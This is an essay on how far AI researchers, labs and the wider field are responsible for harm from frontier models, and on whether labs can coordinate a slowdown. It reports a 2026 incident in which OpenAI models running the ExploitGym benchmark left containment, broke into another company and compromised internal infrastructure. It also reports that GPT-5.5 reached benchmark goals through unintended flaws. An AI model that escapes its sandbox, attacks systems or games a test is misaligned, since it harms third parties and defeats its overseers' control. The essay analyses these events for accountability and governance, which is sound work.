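Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. By this test alone, almost everyone contributes to almost everything. *Causation Outside the Law* (Lipton, 1992) describes a driver who speeds for a while, slows down, and later collides with a truck at an intersection. If he had never sped, he would have reached the intersection at a different time and missed the truck. Yet nobody would call the earlier speeding a cause of the crash, and Lipton thinks this is because it didn't make a crash any more likely. If a professor's lecture runs late and a lab's engineer therefore starts a training run the next morning, the professor contributes to the model only in the sense that the speeding contributed to the crash. By contrast, a method that makes large training runs cheaper makes powerful models, and the harm they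 can do, more likely.

Contributions can also fade with distance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives the example of Caesar crossing the Rubicon. If he hadn't, nobody might be reading the entry today, but his responsibility for that faded long ago. A researcher's contribution may likewise fade as labs modify her method and combine it with hundreds of others. It is hard to say when it has faded completely, but a method that labs adopt a month after publication is clearly closer to the harm than the mathematics behind it.

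### What she should have foreseen

The philosopher Heather Douglas thinks scientists have to consider the foreseeable consequences of their research because everyone has to do so for their actions. Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, calls a person reckless if she knowingly creates an unreasonable risk, and negligent if she creates one without realizing it but should have known better. Suppose a farmer burns the brush off his field in a dry summer, and the fire spreads to his neighbor's land. He was negligent if he never thought about how to control the fire, and reckless if he knew it might spread and lit it anyway.

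Douglas argues against an older view that the search for knowledge is so valuable that scientists should leave its consequences to other people. The physicist Percy Bridgman wrote in 1947 that man could "accept no handicaps" in taking up the challenge of understanding nature. Douglas replies that nobody values knowledge that highly, since we wouldn't hand over our children for biochemical experiments. She also thinks scientists are often the only people who can see a danger in time. Before the first test of a plutonium bomb, physicists on the project worried that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth, a possibility an outsider would hardly have known to ask about. Hans Bethe, one of the physicists, worked out that it couldn't happen.

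Some jobs excuse people from ordinary duties. A defense lawyer may keep quiet about a client's past crimes, but only because the courts assign other people to uncover them. Douglas argues that science has no such arrangement, and that creating one would mean giving overseers power over every important decision in a project. Frontier AI comes slightly closer, since labs and outside evaluators test many models before release. A researcher who publishes a training method might expect those testers to catch dangers that she has no way to test for. But this excuse depends on how good the testing is, and the July break-in happened during a test.

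A researcher can be expected to foresee what a reasonable person in her position would have foreseen. Douglas thinks this is easier to judge for scientists than for most people, because scientists constantly discuss the implications of their work in print. For a machine learning researcher, the best evidence would be what others in the field were discussing when she published. *The Responsible Scientist*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes a book in which the philosopher John Forge takes a similar view, holding scientists responsible for foreseeable outcomes as well as intended ones.

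Her responsibility also depends on what exactly she should have foreseen, since any researcher can predict that somebody will do something bad with AI. Some lawyers handle the same problem by asking whether the harm was of the kind that made the act careless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who drops a can of nitroglycerin. It doesn't explode, but it cuts a man's toe and he bleeds to death. Dropping the can was careless because it might have exploded, so by this test the person who dropped it isn't answerable for the death. Likewise, a researcher who should have foreseen only that her method would make spam cheaper isn't answerable for a break-in.

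The legal philosopher Tony Honoré pointed out in the 2005 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* that much depends on how one describes the risk. "Making powerful models cheaper to misuse" would cover both the spam and the break-in. A fair description is probably specific enough that she could have acted on it.

### What else she could have done

Publishing research that could foreseeably cause harm is wrong only if the risk is also unreasonable. A cheaper training method may help a hospital as well as a criminal. Douglas expects that the vast majority of research should continue, though scientists may have to carry it out differently. When biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms in the 1970s, they paused, met at Asilomar in California, and found ways to reduce the danger before continuing. A machine learning researcher could similarly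 delay a paper, leave out some details, or show it to people who study misuse before publishing.

How much a researcher has to do to prevent harm from her technique depends on how hard it would be for her and how much harm it would prevent. A tenured professor can put off a paper for six months more easily than a doctoral student who needs it to find a job. A researcher is at most partly excused if someone else would soon have published the same method, since two hunters who independently shoot the same man at the same moment are both responsible for his death.

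### When someone else's choice breaks the link

An outside researcher's best defense is usually that the lab made its own decision. In a 1959 book, Honoré and another legal philosopher, H. L. A. Hart, gave an influential account of when such a decision matters. They started with everything necessary for the harm and separated the causes from the mere conditions. When an arsonist burns down a house, the oxygen in the air is necessary, but only the act of lighting the fire counts as a cause. On their account, a cause has to be either a voluntary human act or something abnormal in the circumstances, and certain later acts or abnormal events can break its link to the harm.

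Lipton retells Hart and Honoré's example of a forest fire. A man throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. The flames are about to die out when a stranger deliberately pours gasoline on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré held that the stranger, not the smoker, caused the forest fire. If publishing a method is like throwing the cigarette, and training a dangerous model is like pouring the gasoline, the researcher isn't answerable for the harm.

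English criminal courts have used a version of this rule. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) discusses the Kennedy case, in which a man supplied a drug to another adult, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords held that the supplier had not caused the death, because the other man had made a voluntary and informed decision to inject himself.

Honoré thought that limiting responsibility in this way also protects people's sense of who they are. Otherwise, a student's success in an exam would belong equally to her parents, her teacher, her doctor and her boyfriend. A machine learning professor who uses this limit to deny responsibility for the damage a frontier model does can't also take credit for the drugs it helps to discover.

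The rule protects researchers less than it seems to, because Hart and Honoré made an exception for opportunities that people commonly exploit. If someone leaves a car unlocked overnight in New York and it is stolen, his carelessness is still a cause of the loss, even though the thief acted freely. It is now common knowledge that frontier labs read papers and adopt whatever makes training cheaper, so publishing a new efficiency method looks more like leaving the car unlocked than like throwing the cigarette. The comparison works for the lab's decision to use the method, but less well for what happens afterwards, since labs don't commonly let their agents break into other companies.

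The later act also has to be blameworthy enough. In English and American law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who intervenes usually breaks the link between an earlier act and the harm only if he intended the harm, or sometimes if he was reckless about it. Negligence isn't enough. So a criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital may well break the link to the researcher, while a lab that carelessly lets its own model attack one may not. This is a problem for the view that the labs' control clears everyone else, because accidents are a large part of what people fear from frontier models.

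Critics also doubt that the rule matches ordinary judgment. In one of Hart and Honoré's cases, a man carelessly left an elevator shaft unguarded, and a boy pretending to be the elevator operator invited someone to step in. They hold that the carelessness did not cause the injuries because the boy's trick intervened. Lipton thinks we might still call the open shaft a cause, even if we blame only the boy. *Novus Actus and Beyond* points out that courts don't apply the rule consistently. A criminal who uses a hostage as a shield remains responsible for the death if a police officer shoots the hostage, even though the officer fired deliberately.

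A lab's free choice therefore reduces an outside researcher's responsibility but does not automatically end it. How much it reduces her responsibility depends largely on whether she could have foreseen the choice. Douglas reaches a similar conclusion about research that makes viruses more dangerous in Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?*. She writes that anyone who deliberately released such a virus would be most to blame, but that the scientists who worked out how to make it might be blameworthy too, especially if the misuse was easy to foresee.

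### Taking part

The philosopher Christopher Kutz starts his account of accountability from what people do together. In February 1945, thousands of Allied airmen took part in bombing raids that set fire to Dresden and killed tens of thousands of people. Each airman could truthfully say that the city would have burned without him. If people were accountable only for the difference they each made, none of the airmen would be accountable for the firestorm.

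Kutz (2010), in *Complicitous Accountability*, rejects this. Each airman intentionally took part in the bombing, and Kutz thinks that is enough to make him accountable for what they did together. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, gives the general principle that people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for all of it, whether or not their own part made a difference. Levine adds that the airmen owe things that somebody at home in Iowa doesn't, such as regret, self-scrutiny and perhaps active support for peace with Germany after the war.

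On this view, most researchers outside the labs aren't responsible for what the labs build. A professor who posts a method for anyone to use isn't taking part in OpenAI's next training run, just as a metallurgist who published a better aluminum alloy in 1935 wasn't taking part in the raid on Dresden. The professor would be taking part if she advised a lab on the run or designed the method for its next model. An author who writes that she hopes her method will help people build more capable models is a borderline case, because she shares the labs' aim but hasn't joined their project.

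The Dresden example doesn't quite show that contribution is irrelevant. Every airman who dropped bombs on the city helped to burn it, even if fewer bombs would have been enough. An airman whose plane turned back over the Channel with engine trouble intended the same thing as the others, but it seems odd to hold him accountable for the firestorm in the same way.

Kutz and Douglas therefore disagree about an engineer whose code turned out to be redundant. Kutz can hold her accountable for a harmful model because she helped to build it, while Douglas thinks blame requires a causal connection to the harm. They also disagree about an outside author who ignored an obvious danger. Douglas would blame her, but Kutz's principle doesn't cover her because she didn't join a collective project. Hart and Honoré might excuse her if somebody later chose to do harm with her method. Douglas seems right about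 this author, since neither working alone nor a later wrongdoer's guilt excuses her for ignoring an obvious danger.

### Four researchers

The table applies each account to typical people to make the differences easier to see. None of these philosophers discussed frontier models in the works above.

| Researcher | Hart and Honoré | Douglas | Kutz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of an efficiency method, 2018 | The lab's later choice probably breaks the link | Not negligent, unless she ignored clear warnings | Took no part |
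| Author of a similar method, 2026 | The link may hold, since labs commonly adopt such methods | Has to weigh the danger before publishing | Took no part, unless she worked with a lab |
| Medical-imaging researcher whose idea a lab borrowed | The lab's later choice breaks the link | Could not have foreseen the use | Took no part |
| Engineer at a frontier lab | No break, since she and the company act together | Has to weigh the danger, and knows more about it | Took part |

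Suppose that in 2018 a researcher published a way to halve the cost of training large networks, and every lab now uses it. She may have contributed more to today's models than almost anyone who published later, but people around her were mostly discussing other dangers. That year Dent urged AI researchers to think about failures and misuse. His examples included a Google service that badly overestimated flu outbreaks and a fatal Tesla crash in which the driver had relied on computer assistance. He also thought researchers could do little about a person determined to misuse their work.

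A reasonable author of an efficiency paper would probably not have expected her method to help produce agents that break into companies, although a few people were already writing about far more dangerous AI and Dent cited one of them. She would have had less excuse by the end of 2021, when DeepMind's survey of risks from language models included help with cyberattacks. No single date separates the innocent authors from the others, because the warnings became clearer gradually.

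A doctoral student who posts a similar method in December 2026 can hardly say that the danger never occurred to her. By then the labs' employees had published their joint statement, Bengio had published his letter, and the break-in had been in the news for months. Even if her method is identical to the one from 2018, and contributes less because labs already have something better, she is more answerable for what it leads to, since she could foresee more.

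She may still be right to publish. The typical methods paper probably has no measurable effect on frontier models, and hers might help universities that can't afford big training runs. She would be negligent if she never considered the danger, and reckless if she had good evidence that her method made a dangerous capability much cheaper and published it for a few citations. Even a careful student may miss the danger if her method's advantage appears only in runs far larger than hers.

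The medical-imaging researcher has the best defense of the four. In 2015, a group at the University of Freiburg published U-Net, a network for outlining structures such as cells in microscope images, and it later became a common component of AI image generators. If a teenager uses one of these generators to make fake nude pictures of a classmate, the Freiburg group has contributed in a small way, but nobody designing microscope software in 2015 would have foreseen this. A researcher who later learns that a lab is using her idea dangerously may have something useful to say about it, but that knowledge can't make her earlier work negligent.

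The lab engineer can't point to her employer's free choice to excuse herself, because Hart and Honoré's rule applies only when the later person isn't acting in concert with the earlier one. She is also the most like the airmen over Dresden, although she set out to build or test a model rather than to bomb a city. Her share of the blame depends on whether the work was too dangerous to do the way it was done, and whether she could tell. The OpenAI engineers who noticed unauthorized traffic in May 2026 had more reason to speak up than a colleague who spent the month cleaning training data.

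### The authors of ExploitGym

The July break-in raises the same questions about real people. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) confirms that OpenAI's models were trying to solve ExploitGym at the time. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure, and a research model used only internally was the main cause.

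ExploitGym came mostly from outside the labs. Nine of its 16 authors list UC Berkeley, UC Santa Barbara, Arizona State University or the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy. The other seven list Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, including two from OpenAI. According to a note in the paper, the academics developed the design and the experimental method, while the company staff commented on the design, arranged access to their models and helped run some of the experiments.

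The researchers' work contributed to the break-in. They acknowledged that AI agents could make attacks cheaper and easier, but wrote that resolving the ethical tensions would require discussions beyond the scope of their work. They had also seen agents reach a goal in a way nobody intended. Each of the 898 exercises gives an agent a known security flaw and asks it to use that flaw to obtain a secret code. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 obtained the code 210 times, but in 90 of those cases it did so without using the given flaw, usually by exploiting a different one.

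This was only a hint of what happened in July. Finding another flaw inside an exercise is still a long way from leaving the test and attacking another company, and someone who saw an agent do the first wouldn't expect it to do the second. The paper's main warning was also about a different danger, that attackers would use AI to break into computers, whereas the trouble in July came from a lab's own test.

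It is hard to see what else the benchmark's creators could have done. Limiting it to trusted users would surely still have given OpenAI access. They could also have required anyone running it to isolate the models from the internet, but OpenAI was already trying to do that.

OpenAI's choice to reduce its safeguards does less to clear the ExploitGym researchers than one might expect, because they also ran their experiments with the companies' safety filters off, to measure what the models could do. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an attack. A lab that reduced its safeguards to run ExploitGym was therefore using it much as the researchers had. OpenAI's failure to contain the models was its own, but if that failure was merely negligent, it might not break the legal chain of causation.

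The authors could foresee that models would get better at hacking and might take shortcuts, but probably not that a test would turn into an attack on another company. Mainly for that reason, they bear little or no blame for the break-in. The two OpenAI employees among them might bear more if they helped run the July test, but that would be because of their work at the company, not the paper. Anyone who releases a new version of the benchmark now knows what can happen, and would have a much weaker defense if they left out instructions for containing the models.

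On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack, claiming that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The state's choice of defendant fits this verdict but is weak evidence for it, because a lawsuit gives only one side of the case and plaintiffs tend to sue whoever can pay. Several of the benchmark's authors also work for the University of California, which the state has little wish to sue.

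### Evidence that would change the verdict

The benchmark's authors would look worse if they had expected something like the break-in. Suppose a draft from before May 11, the publication date Willison gives, warned that models might leave a test to look for the answers, and the authors cut the warning to save space. They would have known of the risk and not disclosed it. If any of the milder incidents Amodei mentioned happened before May and the company co-authors knew about them, those co-authors should have told the others.

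Later remarks are less useful. Dawn Song, one of the benchmark's authors and by then also a vice president at Meta, commented in *Pacing the Frontier* that without appropriate safeguards, agents like those she had tested could enable "cyberattacks at scale". But the statement came out a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, so it doesn't show what she expected in May.

Some evidence of what researchers foresaw about their training methods is already public. In 2020, NeurIPS asked authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, so some efficiency papers include a dated record of what the researchers expected. It would be unfair to blame only those who wrote down a danger, since that would teach everyone else to keep their impact discussions vague. But if many researchers mentioned the same danger in similar papers, the rest should probably have thought of it too.

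It would also help to know whether withholding a method would have mattered. If a lab's records show that it was already using the method when the paper came out, the author could not have slowed that lab by keeping quiet. If the lab adopted the method within a week of publication and nobody else found anything similar for two years, she could have given the world two more years to prepare by waiting, and would need a good reason for having published when she did.

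## Whether the frontier labs or the field can act as a group

A researcher who withholds a method alone usually causes only a short delay, because someone else may soon publish something similar. If everyone working on the problem withheld it, the delay could be much longer. A lab that slows down alone has the same difficulty. So it matters whether the labs or the field can act together, and whether they have a duty to organize if they can't yet.

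Philosophers often say that "ought" implies "can". Someone who isn't strong enough to lift a fallen tree off a stranger has no duty to lift it. Ten people could lift it together, but if they are scattered along a road and have never met, it is unclear whether they form a group that could have the duty.

### Companies, committees and strangers

Peter French gave one of the best-known tests of when an organization is an agent. In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), he argued that a company acts in its own right if it has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of posts and powers and rules for recognizing which decisions are the company's. He imagined three executives voting on whether the oil company Gulf should join a uranium cartel. Even if one of them votes yes because of a bribe, Gulf itself joins for its own reasons as long as the vote follows the company's rules and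 fits its policies.

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit reached a similar conclusion through a different argument, which starts from a problem with majority voting. Suppose three directors of a lab agree to delay a model only if it is dangerous and a delay would help.

| Director | Is the model dangerous? | Would a delay help? | Should we delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
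| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for a delay and a majority rejects the delay. To be consistent, the board has to overrule one of these majorities. It could, for instance, vote only on the two reasons and accept what follows, which would delay the model even though two of its three directors oppose the delay. List and Pettit argue that a group that can correct itself like this has views of its own. They think such a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally important choice, can understand and get evidence about its options, and controls which one it takes.

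In 1970, Virginia Held argued in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* that even a crowd could sometimes be responsible for doing nothing. She imagined a subway car in which one stranger begins to strangle another while the rest sit and watch, though together they could easily stop the attacker. Held thought that such a collection can be responsible for failing to act if a reasonable person would find it obvious what to do and doing it would clearly be likely to turn out well.

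Held's other example covers cases where the right action isn't obvious. A building collapses on a man, and the passers-by could free him if they worked together, but they disagree about how, and he dies. She thought they could be responsible for failing to organize themselves to decide on a method, though not for failing to pick a particular one.

Stephanie Collins, a philosopher who works on group duties, argues that a crowd cannot have a duty because it is not an agent. On her view, each person has a duty to take steps towards forming a group that could act. In the subway, both accounts lead to much the same conclusion, that somebody should shout "you take his arms" and that a passenger who shouts and gets no help deserves little blame.

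### One lab, a dozen labs and the whole field

A single lab easily passes French's test because it has a board, a chief executive and rules about who can approve a training run. When Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the company made that decision, regardless of what any one director hoped to gain from it.

List and Pettit's condition about evidence is harder to meet, because a company doesn't automatically know what its employees know. OpenAI, for example, took about two months to understand the unauthorized traffic that its engineers had noticed. This difficulty hardly excuses a company, since it can change how warnings reach the people in charge.

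The dozen or so labs have no common board and no rule for what counts as a joint decision, so they are more like Held's passengers than like a company. But the passengers are strangers with seconds to act, while the labs have had months, and some of their leaders used to be colleagues. The labs' small number also helps. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups organize more easily, partly because each member notices when another stops contributing. Each lab can watch all the others, which would be impossible for the 20,456 people who attended ICML in July.

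For the labs, some joint actions are nearly obvious, such as telling one another how a model got out of its sandbox. A joint slowdown is less obvious. Many people at the labs want the option, but they disagree about what to limit, when to start and who should check compliance. As in the collapsed building case, if Held is right, the labs are responsible for finding a way to choose a limit, but not yet for failing to adopt any particular one.

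The field has no common decision procedure either, and it is far too large for everyone to settle anything by talking. But it does contain group agents, such as the boards of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), which decide what each conference requires. It makes more sense to say these boards have a duty to organize than to say 100,000 researchers do. Three boards could also meet more easily than twelve labs, though their power is narrower, since they can reject a paper but can't stop a training run.

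### Competition law

Unlike passengers who pull an attacker away together, labs that act as a group may face a legal obstacle. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two gas station owners can legally raise their prices after seeing each other's signs, but they can't agree on a price. A lab can likewise delay a model on its own. Several labs that agree to delay their models look more like gas station owners who agree on a price, since their customers all have to wait longer for a better product.

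AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a case filed in September, about a week after Amodei called for a slower pace. The plaintiffs claim that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. The claim is unproven, but any company lawyer would take it as a warning about coordinating with competitors.

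The companies have approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The headline suggests that the administration suspected them of trying to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety rules and an exemption at once. Critics outside the government include Hanley and Rao (2026), who call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

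Antitrust specialists mostly oppose an exemption too, though many would accept a milder measure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked experts from across the political spectrum for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) how the law should treat an agreement to slow down for safety. The most common answer was that the companies need no exemption but guidance would help. For example, a company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. One respondent warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that reduce competition.

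Another respondent doubted that the law lets anyone weigh safety against lost competition at all, and cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected this defense because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. The labs' case for a joint slowdown is similar, since they also say that competition makes their product less safe.

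The law probably allows much other cooperation. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks the labs can do more together under existing law than the argument over a waiver suggests. An agreement on how to seal a sandbox, for example, restricts competition much less than an agreement on when to train. A government could also set the limit itself, in which case the labs would be obeying a law rather than agreeing with one another.

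Competition law may therefore excuse the labs for not signing a pact to slow down, but they have no such excuse for failing to ask the government which agreements they may sign. Getting an answer needn't take long. In April 2020 the Justice Department took only days to clear a plan by medical suppliers to coordinate deliveries of protective equipment during the pandemic.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have done together

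The labs' most promising step so far is an exchange of measurements. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models. Loss is an average over a test text:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, and one that always gives it 1/2 has a loss of about 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is 4 and 2 in these examples.

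Pachocki proposed that developers commit to shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Sam Altman hoping that "we" could agree to such limits as a field. Altman must have meant the companies at the frontier, because a limit on pretraining loss would require nothing of a professor who writes tumor software.

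The same post called on Anthropic and Google to publish their figures. Four days later Kaplan published Anthropic's curve and wrote that he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. He described the limits as ones each lab could adopt on its own. That wording may matter legally, since a limit a company sets for itself is easier to defend than one it agreed on with a rival.

The two companies have not yet agreed on a limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that Pachocki didn't say who would judge whether a lab had crossed a limit. The two curves also can't serve as a common scale, because OpenAI tested its models on its own private code and labs divide text into tokens differently. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a test set for everyone.

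A lab could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, and since −ln 0 is infinite, one such token in the test text makes the loss infinite, even if the model is otherwise capable. Auditors would spot this trick, but they might miss a subtler one or disagree about whether an unusual training method counts as cheating.

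The bigger problem is that a limit on pretraining would miss much of the gain in capabilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase also observes that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If the labs had adopted a limit just beyond GPT-4's loss in 2023, it would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

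Anthropic worries that such a limit would encourage labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and to spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang. Somebody could steal it, or the lab could use it to advance suddenly when the limit ended. Larsen and colleagues would also like to limit research into better training methods, but they support Pachocki's proposal even without that. This seems right, because a flawed limit that several labs kept would still give them some practice in deciding together, and they could add to it later.

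The day after Kaplan's article, the two companies went further on a narrower subject. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it about what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates. Both plan to move their own systems to newer cryptography without these weaknesses by the middle of 2027, instead of several years later. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) calls the announcement a "rare joint statement".

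This shows that two rivals can coordinate quickly about what to keep secret, at least when a government is involved. The case fits Held's subway example fairly well, because warning the government and replacing weak cryptography were obvious steps that didn't require either company to fall behind the other. The statement doesn't show that they could agree to slow down. It defends the research that found the weaknesses on the grounds that slowing legitimate work wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

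### What the field has tried

The field's own attempts at restraint go back further. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's doctoral thesis at Oxford, studies three of them using 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse, then released larger versions in stages over the next nine months. This plan could work only if everyone else with enough computing power to build an equivalent model held back too. A student in Munich who believed he had reproduced GPT-2 planned to publish his model, but changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. In August, however, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own version.

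With GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI kept the model on its own computers and let customers send requests to it. Most leading developers now do the same with their best models. OpenAI could carry out this experiment, the more durable of the two, without the field's agreement because few people could afford to train a comparable model.

Shevlane's other case is the conferences. In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. The organizers sent 13 of the 9,467 submissions to ethics reviewers and rejected four on ethical grounds. The following year NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* (Olteanu, Ekstrand and colleagues, 2023) describes how other conferences adopted similar but usually less strict rules. ICLR, for example, encouraged an ethics statement but didn't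 require one. The conferences devoted to responsible AI had no explicit requirement of this kind, even though the idea came partly from researchers in that area.

More recent rules require authors to give their work some thought but rarely to hold it back. NeurIPS said in its 2025 instructions that it would reject any paper without a checklist, but authors could answer "no" to a question if they gave a reason. ICML required an impact statement that year, but for many papers it accepted a stock sentence saying that the work had many possible consequences and none needed special mention. Authors could meet either conference's requirement without delaying or changing their work.

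Conferences can enforce their rules strictly. In 2025 the computer vision conference CVPR rejected 19 papers because their authors had badly neglected their duties as reviewers. But bad reviewing is easier to recognize than dangerous research, and a rejected author can still post her paper online. Once it is public, Shevlane explains, she can demand at most a citation from anyone who uses her ideas. A patent would let her refuse to license the method to a lab, but few researchers apply for patents on what they publish, and the applicants are sometimes the labs.

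Shevlane concluded that reformers had achieved minor successes but that progress was slow, with resistance from both researchers and the institutions the reformers wanted to change. Part of the reason is that scientific publishing exists to help people check and build on one another's work. A conference could not keep a method from frontier labs without also keeping it from most of its own readers.

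Many researchers have therefore asked governments to act. The open letter that Hinton and Bengio joined on October 13, 2026, proposed an international body to set standards for containing AI models during tests. Labs would report every containment failure to this body, and the reports would eventually become public. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, told the Canadian news site BetaKit that the group wrote it after talking to people in AI and computer security.

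The letter shows that part of the field can agree on a specific request within a few months of an accident. But its roughly 400 signatories equal only about 2 percent of ICML's attendance, and they can't commit the rest of the field to anything. Granting the request would also require nothing of most researchers, since mainly the labs would have failures to report. In their July statement, lab employees similarly asked a government to act. If governments create the body, it will be hard to tell how much the letter contributed, because Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already raised a similar idea in September.

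### Whether the field can withhold what the labs need

Researchers outside the labs have some leverage over them. Universities train many of the people the labs hire, conferences give lab scientists an audience, and criticism from a respected professor can embarrass a company. Withholding cooperation would put pressure on a lab only if enough researchers joined in and the lab couldn't easily replace what they provided.

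The clearest success was a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university. In 2018 more than 50 AI researchers announced that they would stop collaborating with KAIST because it had opened a research center with an arms manufacturer. Its president promised not to develop autonomous weapons that lacked meaningful human control, and the researchers ended the boycott within days. They had made one specific demand of an institution that depended on academic partners. The promise may have required KAIST to give up little, however, since its president said that it had never intended to build such weapons.

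A similar attempt against Google achieved less. In 2021 FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, suspended Google's sponsorship after the two leaders of the company's AI ethics team left in a bitter dispute, but Google did not rehire them.

People inside the companies have had more success. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, though it dropped that promise in 2025. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board reinstated him within days. This is strong evidence that employees can change a frontier lab's decision by threatening to leave together, although they did it to get their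 chief executive back, not to slow the company down.

Amodei thinks recruits can have a similar effect one at a time. In his November essay, which Mowshowitz quotes, he says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates mention the practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead its rivals about why people go there.

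Amodei's account is plausible, but he has an interest in it, and it describes competition between labs. A rival may copy one of Anthropic's practices to win back recruits. It would have less reason to copy a long pause in training, since many researchers want to work on the best models. The field would have to act differently, for example by persuading good students to refuse to work at any lab that lacked some safeguard, and there is no clear case of that changing what a frontier lab does.

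The field's influence may also be weakening. Labs hire from all over the world, so a boycott by a few departments would leave them plenty of candidates. As AI does more of their research, labs may need fewer new graduates. A company that publishes less also needs fewer reviewers.

Held's duty to organize is therefore much stronger for the labs. They are few, they control the training runs, and two of the strongest have already started comparing measurements. The field's duty is weaker and falls mostly on people with some power to organize others, such as conference boards, department heads and famous scientists. They might achieve the most by supporting lab employees who raise objections, because a lab would find those employees harder to replace than its conference sponsorships.

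### What would show that either group can restrain frontier development

The loss curves would give outsiders one way to check the labs. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's loss has been falling by about 0.156 a year since early 2026. If the company stayed at a common limit for six months, its loss would end up about 0.078 above that trend. That gap is more than three times what the loss used to fall in a year, so it should be visible, though OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

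A flat curve wouldn't be enough, because a lab may have failed to improve. The labs would need to announce the limit in advance and name outsiders to check it. The checkers would also need to see whether a lab had moved its computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The most convincing evidence would be a lab that stopped at the limit when it was ready to train something better and a rival was about to overtake it. It would also help if a third company joined, preferably one that is behind, since it would have more to lose by agreeing to stay there.

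The field could act through its main conferences, whose boards already have the power to refuse sponsorship and recruiting booths to any lab that doesn't publicly report its containment failures. If labs then disclosed failures they had been keeping private, and their internal messages showed that the conferences' rule was the reason, researchers would have changed what frontier labs do. They would still have to show that they could slow a lab down. To test that, the conferences could ask authors to wait six months before posting a powerful new training method online. A lab's records would later show whether the wait had delayed its use of the method.
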